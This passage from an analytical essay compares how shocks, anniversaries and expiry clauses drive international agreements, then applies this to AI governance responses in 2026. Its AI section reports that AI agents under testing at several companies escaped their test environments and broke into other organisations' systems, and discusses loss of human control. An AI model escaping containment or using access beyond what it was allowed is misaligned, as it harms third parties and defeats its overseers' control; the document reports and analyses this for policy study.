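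The renewable energy agency shows how long a ready proposal may have to wait. An international commission suggested a similar agency in 1980. The German politician Hermann Scheer wrote a memorandum for one in 1990 and got the proposal into his government's programme in 2002. In 2004 Germany hosted a conference on renewable energy at which 154 high-level government representatives adopted a declaration that did not mention the agency. Oil prices then rose steeply, wind turbine makers lobbied hard, and governments founded the agency in January 2009. This is close to what Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict, but the price rise took several years, so it was not a sudden shock.

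Dissatisfied states also needed to agree with each other. When they did, they changed or built on an existing organisation, but when they were divided, those that wanted change had to set up something new. Votes in the International Energy Agency still depended largely on how much oil each member had imported in 1973. Several attempts to redistribute the votes in the 1990s failed because powerful members would have lost by it.

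### Anniversaries and other conspicuous dates

Manulak makes the strongest case that dates matter. He starts with the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where 178 countries agreed on a large set of environmental reforms. He argues that no shock explains the timing. The problems had been building for at least a decade, and the main proposals had been prominent for five years. The countries met in 1992 chiefly because it was twenty years after the first UN environment conference, in Stockholm.

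He explains this as a coordination problem. Reforming an institution takes a lot of work before any talks begin, because each government has to study the options, settle disputes between its ministries and get a mandate from its cabinet. That work is wasted unless most other governments do it at the same time. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag.

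In an invented example, a government gets 4 units if everyone prepares and the reform succeeds, 0 if it prepares and others don't, and 3 if it leaves things as they are. Preparing is worthwhile only if the chance that the others will all prepare is above 0.75. If success depends on ten other governments, each of which will independently prepare with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten do is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The government therefore does not prepare, even though nearly all the others are likely to. If a famous date raises each probability to 0.98 without changing the reform itself, the chance rises to about 0.82 and the government prepares.

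Manulak compares six occasions in the history of UN environmental institutions:

| Occasion | Good reason to change institutions? | Did expectations settle on the date? | Major change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nairobi, 1982 | No | Yes | No |
| UN debate on sustainable development, 1987 | Yes | No | No |
| Rio, 1992 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Johannesburg, 2002 | Yes | No | No |
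| Rio, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In his account, change needs both a good reason and a shared date. The Nairobi conference had a prominent date, a tenth anniversary, but it changed little because the United States, Britain and others thought the existing institutions were adequate.

The comparison between 1987 and 1992 is the most useful because the proposals were largely the same. In 1987 governments broadly liked the recommendations of a UN commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland. But some expected negotiations to start at once and others were already thinking of a possible conference in 1992, so governments postured and waited. This supports the worry that a planned conference can also delay agreement, since governments save their concessions for it. Perhaps the reforms would have come sooner if nobody had expected a conference.

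A big difficulty with this comparison is that the Cold War ended between the two dates. Colgan and colleagues find new energy institutions in the same years, 1991 to 1994, and attribute them to the collapse of the Soviet Union. Manulak attributes the new environmental institutions to an anniversary, but energy had no such anniversary. The end of the Cold War seems quite likely to have made many kinds of agreement easier in those years, in which case the anniversary deserves less credit than Manulak gives it. The anniversary could still explain why governments met to discuss the environment in June 1992 in particular.

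The same problem affects his more general evidence. More than a third of the UN's global environmental treaties date from two bursts of two years each, in the early 1970s and early 1990s, compared with about 7 percent if treaties were spread evenly over sixty years. But this doesn't show what caused the bunching. Conspicuous environmental disasters also preceded the Stockholm conference, and Manulak counts them among the reasons it became so prominent.

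It is also hard to say in advance which dates will matter. Johannesburg in 2002 was ten years after Rio and thirty after Stockholm, yet he classes it as a date when expectations diverged. If a date counts as a focal point only when governments later converge on it, the theory is circular in the same way as one that counts a shock only when a treaty follows. For cases up to 1992, he could check archives for what officials expected at the time. Many archives stay closed for thirty years, so for 2002 and 2012 he had to rely mainly on outcomes.

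Much of what these conferences produced did not deepen agreements. The 1992 Rio conference created a Commission on Sustainable Development, and the anniversary conference twenty years later decided to abolish it because it was failing. New institutions can make it easier to agree on stricter duties later, but counting them will overstate how much states have promised.

Manulak thinks a crisis often works for the same reason as an anniversary, by getting everyone to look at the same problem at once. The ozone hole revealed the results of many years of CFC use, and the financial crisis of 2008 exposed old gaps in financial regulation. If he is right, a shock close to a planned conference should add less than one that arrives when no meeting is due, because the conference would have gathered governments anyway. But if shocks work mainly by changing beliefs, a shock and a planned conference together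 should have more effect than either alone. Nobody has yet compared these predictions across a large number of treaties.

### Agreements that expire

An expiry date is a stronger deadline than a review conference. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) studies a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, rather than only famous treaties. Most agreements in the sample have a limited duration, including just over half of the environmental ones and more than 80 percent of the economic ones.

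This surprised scholars who thought that states make their promises believable by binding themselves permanently. An earlier paper, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005), explained limited duration as insurance. Governments don't know how an agreement will turn out, and some might refuse a permanent one. Koremenos found that they choose a limited duration more often when uncertainty is high and when they are more averse to risk, and less often when limiting the duration is costly.

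That supports the suggestion that a scheduled review can make the first agreement easier to reach. It does not show that treaties with an end date become deeper, and her explanation of why states choose end dates makes this hard to test. In a hypothetical example, 45 percent of treaties in fast-changing fields deepen, compared with 5 percent in slow-changing fields, whether or not they have an end date. Of 100 treaties with an end date, 80 are in fast-changing fields and 20 in slow-changing ones, so 36 plus 1, or 37, deepen. Of 100 permanent treaties, 20 are in fast-changing fields and 80 in slow-changing ones, so 9 plus 4, or 13, deepen. Treaties with end dates deepen nearly three times as often, even though the end dates have no effect.

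To measure the effect of the clause, researchers would have to compare treaties in similarly uncertain fields and see what happened each time one came up for renewal. They would also have to record whether each change made the treaty stronger or weaker, because renewal gives a disappointed government a chance to ask for weaker duties or to leave. A treaty that would otherwise have survived for decades may also lapse.

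### How far this carries over to security

Arms control is quite different from these fields. A government that has lost an investment case can refuse on its own to sign new treaties, but one that has been frightened by a hidden weapons programme needs other governments to accept inspectors. If governments learn mainly from their own misfortunes, those that were not frightened may block a treaty that requires consensus. Shocks will therefore probably deepen security agreements less often than the investment results suggest, unless they frighten many states at once or, as in Iraq, leave the most likely objector without influence.

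Security shocks are also harder to count than investment claims, which are mostly on record, because secret weapons programmes may never come to light. A list of exposed violations partly reflects how good detection was, so using it would bias any comparison towards agreements that already have good inspectors, or towards countries that have lost a war.

Energy is the nearest match, since exporters deliberately used oil as a weapon in the 1973 embargo. Importers responded by forming a club of 16 countries that excluded the exporters. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had at first wanted it to be openly hostile to OPEC. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also began as a club, after India's nuclear test. When rivals are part of the problem, a shock may deepen commitments among friends more easily than it produces a deeper agreement that includes everyone.

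Some evidence suggests that dates matter in security too. Members of the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal arrangement for stopping shipments of weapons of mass destruction, used its tenth and fifteenth anniversaries to update it. Manulak also cites the NPT's extension on its twenty-fifth anniversary, but this is a poor example of a symbolic date because the treaty required a decision then. It is better evidence for the effect of the expiry clauses that Koremenos studied.

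Policy also seems to stay stable for long periods and then change suddenly. Changes in countries' troop deployments, foreign aid and trade are mostly small, with a few very large ones, and the large jumps are more marked where policy is harder to change. Security treaties that need consensus are very hard to change, so one would expect long quiet periods and occasional leaps. But one can't tell from this pattern alone whether accidents or conferences caused the leaps.

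Researchers could build the missing count by following Birkland's work on American disasters, which started from the disasters and then examined what followed. Nuclear safety would be a sensible place to try this internationally, because the international scale for nuclear accidents rates them by severity whether or not any government responds with a treaty, and the review meetings have fixed dates. There have been very few accidents as serious as Chernobyl and Fukushima, so researchers would have to include many smaller ones, most of which probably changed nothing.

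## What the AI incidents of 2026 have changed between governments

In July 2026, AI agents that companies were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. By then, governments had been holding regularly scheduled meetings about AI for almost three years. This makes AI a useful case to follow as it unfolds, because the meetings before July show roughly what governments achieved through scheduled meetings without such a shock. The comparison is limited because governments have had less than five months to react.

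### The calendar before the incidents

The first AI safety summit was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The Next Web reported that 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the opportunities and dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The declaration did not commit anyone to a specific measure, but it started a series of summits.

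The Seoul summit of May 2024 went further. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, governments planned to share test data and work towards compatible testing guidelines through their new AI safety institutes, though their statement gave few specifics. They also agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, and wanted proposals ready before the next summit. Sixteen companies separately promised to set their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below them.

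Governments then let the date pass. The Paris summit of February 2025 was mostly about investment and wide access to AI, and it produced no common thresholds. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 ended with a voluntary declaration, mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

| Step | What it added | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A shared description of the risks | Signed | Signed |
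| Seoul, May 2024 | A plan to set thresholds for severe risk | Signed | Did not sign |
| Lima, November 2024 | US–China statement on nuclear decisions | Agreed | Agreed |
| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration on sharing AI's benefits | Signed | Signed |

Presidents Biden and Xi made the Lima statement outside the summit series, when they met during a gathering of Pacific economies. They agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No incident prompted the statement. By the measure of Downs and colleagues it has little depth, because neither government was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine. But both did agree to refrain from one specific thing. In 2025 the UN added two more regular processes, a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue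 on governing it.

None of these steps created a binding duty or an inspector. This poor record is not a fair test of scheduled review in general, because the AI summits had no binding text to revise and each host chose the subject. The Montreal Protocol's meetings, by contrast, had limits to tighten, expert panels that reported beforehand, and a procedure that bound every member.

### What happened in July

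OpenAI said in July that its agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, according to *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* in The Straits Times. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests.

These incidents count as a shock because something many officials had considered a hypothetical danger actually happened. They were accidents rather than revealed violations, because no international agreement prohibited them. Like Three Mile Island, they exposed a hazard without doing much harm in other countries.

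### How the responses score

The table applies the four questions to the main responses of the next four months.

| Date in 2026 | Response | What does it ask for? | Is it binding? | Who checks? | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Testing by companies, shared incident reports, study of a new institution | No | Nobody | Neither |
| 25–26 September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Talks on risks and benefits, and a line for incidents | No | Nobody | Both |
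| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Internal controls and outside auditors | No | Auditors, and an overseer to be named | US only |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Common evaluation methods, published findings, early warnings | No | National authorities and independent evaluators | Neither |
| 19 November | Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions, by the American account | No | Nobody | Both |

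The White House accord is a promise by companies to one government (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It therefore does not deepen any agreement between states. It is most like what American nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island, when they set up an institute to inspect one another.

#### What the texts ask of governments

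*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026) contains the official text of the September call. Its signatories want companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. But only governments can make testing mandatory, and the signatories did not promise to do so in their own countries. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

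The last idea is the outline of a trigger clause, and it would be a real addition if governments adopted it. It depends on defined thresholds, which governments agreed in Seoul to develop but did not finish. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister and one of the call's two initiators, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA.

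The US–China channel is closer to a duty. In a fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese government's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same two items in nearly the same words. The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and wrote that both leaders had agreed to use the term, while the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and mentions no such agreement. The difference does no harm in itself, but the two governments issued separate accounts and published no joint text.

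Neither account explains when anyone must use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. That proposal would start to define which incidents qualify, but the fact sheet did not include it.

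The Early Notification Convention specifies which nuclear accidents a state must report and what the report must include. The US–China channel has no published rules of this kind. Even with such rules, one government could warn the other only after a company had found out what its systems did and told the authorities. After the July attack, OpenAI needed about a week to work out that its own agents had probably carried it out.

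The Paris Call has the most detailed commitments. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), governments and companies commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to a shared public repository. Global News reports that they also promised early warning systems for serious cyber incidents and for loss of human control over an AI system. According to BetaKit, companies agreed to allow some outside testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong.

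The Paris Call is shallower than this list suggests. Signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. This adds nothing in countries without such standards, and in countries with demanding ones, companies must already meet them. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the text also has no shared limits on risk. In Seoul, the companies had promised to set their own limits and to hold back a model that exceeded them. The Paris signatories cite those commitments as groundwork but did not go beyond them on this point.

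The understanding reached in Shenzhen is broader than the Lima statement but less well recorded. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television the next day. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). In Xinhua's wording, which Rediff also prints, Xi called for cooperation against security risks and for AI to remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions.

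"Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike or that an officer switched the system on a week earlier. The Lima statement covered one decision, the use of nuclear weapons, and both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding is known only from one official's interview, so it is hard to treat as a commitment by China.

#### Legal force and checking

None of the five responses legally binds any state. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the September call creates no agency, thresholds or testing regime, and that governments would still have to negotiate all three.

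Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, argued that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate, while companies carry on as before. He said the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under European law and laws against hacking (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). In Canada, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris Call, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. A French safety group, CeSIA, also said the text lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc.

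Spielkamp's point is strong for the companies in the July incidents, since breaking into computers is already illegal in most countries. It is weaker for governments worried about what a rival state is developing, because they cannot enforce their own laws there. Voluntary nuclear texts have a mixed record of leading to binding rules. The IAEA's guidelines on reporting accidents gave negotiators a ready draft in 1986, but the Vienna Declaration of 2015 was still not binding eleven years later.

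The Paris Call is the only response agreed between governments that provides for any checking, which it leaves to national authorities and independent evaluators. The planned repository would be the only international means of comparing their findings. Some of the institutes that might do the technical work already cooperate in a network that the Call mentions, so the repository may be set up without a treaty.

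#### Who signed

Reports differ on how many countries joined the September call. The Finnish president's list names 22 people. Two of them lead Finland and one is the president of the European Commission, so the list covers 20 countries and the Commission. The Straits Times gives the same total, counting Singapore, the EU and 19 others. Hindustan Times counts 22 leaders, which matches the number of people on the list. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the Commission in the version that the Netherlands published a day later. Either another country had joined by then or the count includes Finland twice.

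Who signed the September call matters more than how many did. Ten of the 20 countries that signed, including Norway and Finland, had not signed at Bletchley, so the call brought in new governments. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India, which had all signed at Bletchley, did not sign the call. Its supporters therefore include few of the countries where companies build the most capable models.

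Fewer governments signed in November than in September. The Paris Call's official list, which remains open, names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All of them except France had signed in September, so 15 of the September countries did not initially sign the more detailed text. Global News also names Japan as an endorser, but the only Japanese name on the official list is a company, Sakana AI.

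Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed alongside the six governments. Google and Meta did not, though both had joined the Seoul commitments. Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. Because OpenAI and Anthropic signed, the text has some reach in the United States without the American government, but a company can withdraw from a voluntary promise more easily than a state can leave a treaty.

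### Would governments have acted anyway?

The order of events helps to separate the July incidents from the other pressures on governments:

- **19 May.** Beijing announces that Trump and Xi agreed at their summit the previous week to hold government talks on AI.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face discloses that it has been attacked.
- **21 July.** Reuters reports that the two governments are planning AI talks.
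- **8 September.** Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warns that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade.
- **16 September.** The Norwegian press reports that Støre has been calling other governments about AI.
- **20 September.** American and Chinese officials discuss a channel for AI concerns.
- **21 September.** Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launch their call at the UN.

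#### The US–China talks

The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI before the July incidents, so the incidents were not necessary for it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) dates the announcement to 19 May, two months before the attack became public, and the South China Morning Post (2026) described the plan at the time as a formal dialogue on governing AI.

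The two presidents also met often. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists meetings in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, with another expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Officials preparing for four meetings in eight months need things for their leaders to announce, and an exchange of views on AI requires less commitment than most.

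The incident channel is more likely to be an effect of the July incidents. The May announcement covered only talks, and the channel first appears in reports of the preparations for September, after several companies had admitted that their agents had broken into other systems. Berkowitz notes that some people compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up their original hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, so rivals have done this after a scare before. But no official account links the channel to the July incidents, and an emergency line is an obvious proposal in any talks about a dangerous technology.

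Another explanation is rivalry. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand after forming AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. The claim flatters Beijing, and it cannot explain why the talks began, because the May agreement came before the Shanghai conference.

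The dialogue began roughly on time. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) links to an earlier story, dated 11 November, whose headline cites the US Treasury Secretary as saying that the United States and China had launched a new AI dialogue. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the launch alone does not show that the dialogue has produced results.

#### The September call

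Warnings from inside the AI companies, rather than the incidents, may explain the call by Norway and Finland. Støre gave this explanation himself in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), saying that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products. He was referring to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who had all just called for slower development. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

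The timing supports him, since the call came 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack but only 13 days after Coxon's warning. The warnings also did not depend entirely on the incidents. More than 1,200 AI workers signed a statement asking the American government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" AI development. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* reports that they were concerned about AI systems that could soon automate AI research.

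However, governments had heard serious warnings before July without doing anything similar. In March 2026 a group of AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former presidents and prime ministers called on governments to treat the lack of AI governance as a coming crisis, in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. No call by some twenty national leaders followed that appeal within two weeks. One difference in September was that the incidents had already happened, and the official text mentions them before the warnings. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) also connects the September call to the Hugging Face breach.

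The warnings also came from different people. A company head calling his own product dangerous is much more striking than a former president saying so. Because both differences were present at once, we cannot tell how much each contributed. Birkland's work on disasters found that events can mobilise groups which then push for change, so it would lead us to expect this combination of incidents as evidence and company insiders as advocates.

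The call appeared when it did because of the diplomatic calendar. Støre said on 16 September that he would raise AI at the UN General Assembly the following week, when most of the leaders he needed would be in one city. The scientific panel published a brief on the loss of human control on the same day as the call, and Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed both, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). This fits Manulak's account, in which governments act when they have both a good reason and a shared date. France also used a scheduled event, holding its Paris Call meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The Paris Call text cites the September call as part of the groundwork.

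### Moves in the other direction

The American government opposed international rules on AI throughout this period. On the Saturday before the UN meeting, Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026)). But in his opening remarks that day, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. After the summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

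Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States also asked the G20 not to govern AI. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation the same day Xi urged coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

The two countries also kept competing over access to computing power. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. American chip controls on China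 date from 2022, so the July incidents explain at most a small part of these restrictions, though they may have made AI look more powerful and the United States less willing to share it with a rival.

The earlier formula for a single government's decision helps explain the American record. The incidents may well have raised the government's estimate of the danger, since it pursued the channel and asked companies for outside auditors. It gave up very little by taking those measures. International limits could make it lose a lead over China, and it refused them both before and after July. Similarly, after the nuclear accidents, governments quickly accepted a duty to warn each other but resisted paying to upgrade old reactors.

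Domestic politics may matter more than either shocks or scheduled review. The Biden administration signed at Bletchley and in Seoul without an incident to prompt it. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris text in 2025 and joined neither multilateral call in 2026, even though AI systems had by then broken into real companies. The talks on biological weapons also began to progress only after an American election.

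Britain stayed out of the September call, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

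## Should AI governance expect growth only after an incident?

By late November 2026, the United States and China had not accepted a binding limit on AI, despite three years of scheduled meetings and four months of reaction to the July incidents. Some people who study AI governance expect strict international rules only after a crisis, others doubt that a useful crisis will ever come, and others think it is a mistake to wait for one.

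### The argument that a crisis may have to come first

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London policy institute Chatham House in March 2026, argue that rapid progress may need a crisis. They start from the positions of the two leading AI powers. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from a treaty. China cannot accept checks that would let outsiders see model weights, the learned numbers that determine how an AI system behaves. The two governments agreed in May to hold talks, but this weakens the premise only slightly, because talks impose no limits and Wilkinson and colleagues had already allowed for cooperation on narrow subjects.

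Their next premise is that public bodies are too weak to impose rules on companies. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which they say is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Companies also hold most of the information about what their systems can do. These are good reasons to expect weak checking, but a government could fix much of the problem with a bigger budget and a disclosure law, neither of which requires a disaster.

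They argue that a crisis matters because it gives leaders less time, weakens those who normally block decisions and makes the consequences of inaction look worse. They accept that crises don't reliably lead to good rules. Their last premise is that preparation determines the quality of the response, because leaders in a hurry use the institutions and drafts they already have. They support this premise with three cases.

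In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at once, and experts understood how the trouble spread. Central banks and finance ministries were already in place to respond. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. They also began scoring the largest banks, and any bank that scores above a threshold must automatically hold more capital and accept closer supervision. Poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little say in these reforms.

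In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked a computer's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped the attack by buying a domain name. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues say was because no body had authority over such attacks. UN experts had been developing norms on which targets states should leave alone since at least 2015, so WannaCry can at most have reinforced those norms, though Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with clarifying them.

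They treat the response to COVID-19 as the failure to avoid. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19 to 36 million, yet they find that the pandemic produced few or no lasting international mechanisms. They blame disputes over the virus's origin, distrust of experts and competition for vaccines. This verdict is a little harsh, because by the time they published it, the amended International Health Regulations had been in force for most countries for six months.

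Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if it harms all the major powers alike, has a clear cause, and occurs in a field with respected experts and working institutions. Three cases can't establish this, because only the financial crisis led to strong international rules, and it differed from the other two in several ways. The point about institutions does fit the IAEA's role after Chernobyl.

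*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) makes a less qualified claim, that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis". The world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations, and the IAEA emerged after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The claim is more plausible for founding an institution than for tightening a rule, since the members of the Montreal Protocol added HFCs to the treaty without any disaster.

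The nuclear example is also weaker than it looks. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Soon after the war, governments discussed the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, describes research attributing the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Governments were unusually open to radical ideas for several years after the bombings, but that period ended without agreement.

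### Does AI meet the conditions for a quick treaty?

Researchers who study past disasters for lessons about AI have identified five conditions that set Chernobyl apart from other disasters, and they doubt that AI meets them.

| Condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | AI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted body that can convene states and draft a text | The IAEA | None, though national institutes cooperate in a network |
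| A clear cause | Fallout from one Soviet reactor | OpenAI identified its own agents as the probable attackers in about a week |
| Harm across borders | Contamination in much of Europe | Break-ins at companies, with little harm abroad |
| Governments with compatible interests | Moscow supported new rules | Washington opposes global regulation |
| A solution ready to use | IAEA guidelines | Voluntary texts and unofficial draft treaties |

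AI meets only the condition of a clear cause reasonably well, and the cause of a more serious incident could be much harder to identify. If AI systems crashed a financial market, the fault might lie with a model, the company that deployed it, an attacker, or several systems reacting to one another.

However, governments have reached stronger agreements without some of these conditions. The ozone hole had no agreed cause in 1987, and Iraq's secret nuclear work had harmed nobody abroad. COVID-19 met two of the conditions, with modest results. The list is therefore more useful as a guide to preparation than as a set of requirements for AI governance. Governments can't control whether the next incident has a clear cause, but they can build an institution and draft a text at any time.

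### Doubts about warning shots

In AI debates, a warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger credible while there is still time to act. Sceptics think a usable one may never come, because it would have to be sudden, shocking, traceable to AI and early enough, and it would also have to turn people against risky development.

An AI incident might not lead governments to deepen their safety agreements. A pandemic engineered with an AI system's help might look natural, and investigators still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from. After a large cyberattack, governments might buy more AI for defence. Smaller incidents might come so steadily that each one seems normal.

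Suppose, for illustration, that an incident has a 70 percent chance of meeting each of the five requirements, independently. It then has a 0.7^5, or about 0.17, chance of meeting all five, which supports the sceptics. But if there are ten such incidents, the chance that at least one meets all five is about 0.84. The sceptics therefore need to assume something more, such as that serious incidents will be rare or that each one will make the next less shocking. The second assumption is plausible, though nobody has measured this effect for AI.

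A warning shot could also come too late. An AI system that can cause a disaster serious enough to convince governments to act may be able to cause an irreversible one. By then hospitals and banks may depend on the system, which would give governments a reason to accept a partial repair rather than switch it off.

A third complaint is that the idea of a warning shot is circular. People say they will take the danger seriously after a warning shot, but they call something a warning shot only if it persuades them. They can read a near miss as a sign of danger or as proof that the defences worked, as they still do with the nuclear near misses of the Cold War. The only real remedy, as with shocks in general, is to write down beforehand which events will count.

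The AI scientist Yann LeCun holds that the recent incidents are engineering failures. Someone who agrees can argue that the remedy is better engineering, not a treaty. LeCun may well be right about July, but that doesn't rule out a treaty. Reactor accidents were engineering failures too, and governments still found it worthwhile to promise to warn each other. His explanation can also be tested. If faulty test environments were the cause, break-outs should become rarer as companies repair those environments. If break-outs keep recurring in new forms as the systems become more capable, his explanation will look much weaker.

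### The case for acting before any disaster

Others think it is a mistake to wait for an incident. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

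One argument against waiting for an incident starts from the claim that many experts see about a 10 percent chance of future AI causing human extinction. That figure reflects opinions rather than a measured frequency, but governments routinely guard against dangers they think much less likely. The argument also assumes that developers are not on track to make such systems safe before building them, a premise that is explicitly not defended in full. If both premises are right, the first serious failure could leave nobody alive to learn from it.

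Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any AI system with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Some models already exceed the limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used roughly 4 × 10^24 operations. Checking compliance would rely on the specialised chips that large-scale training needs. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

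Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would sacrifice benefits, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets, and that the political will for it does not exist. They want a text ready for when leaders are willing to act, so they ask for much of the same preparation as Wilkinson and colleagues. The two groups disagree mainly over whether to press for the treaty before then.

A less demanding proposal is to agree on red lines, meaning a few things that no AI system or developer may do. More than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts called for them at the UN in September 2025. Chesterman thinks the main global gap is the lack of red lines, especially for AI that humans could not control or contain. A narrow ban should be easier to accept than a general halt, but someone has to define "uncontrollable" precisely enough to test. Governments never finished the thresholds they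 promised in Seoul, which suggests that writing such definitions is difficult.

Governments can understand a danger without showing restraint. Some supporters of early action argue that leaders don't need a disaster to act, because AI threatens their own lives, and governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. But the physicist Leo Szilárd's warning to American leaders about the danger of nuclear fission helped to start the American bomb programme. His efforts to persuade physicists to keep fission research secret had at best limited success, by Hatz's account.

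### How many doublings fit into a negotiation?

Past delays can be compared with the speed of AI development. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) estimates that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person, doubles about every four months. Dividing each delay in months by four gives the number of doublings $n$, and the length of task grows by a factor of $2^n$.

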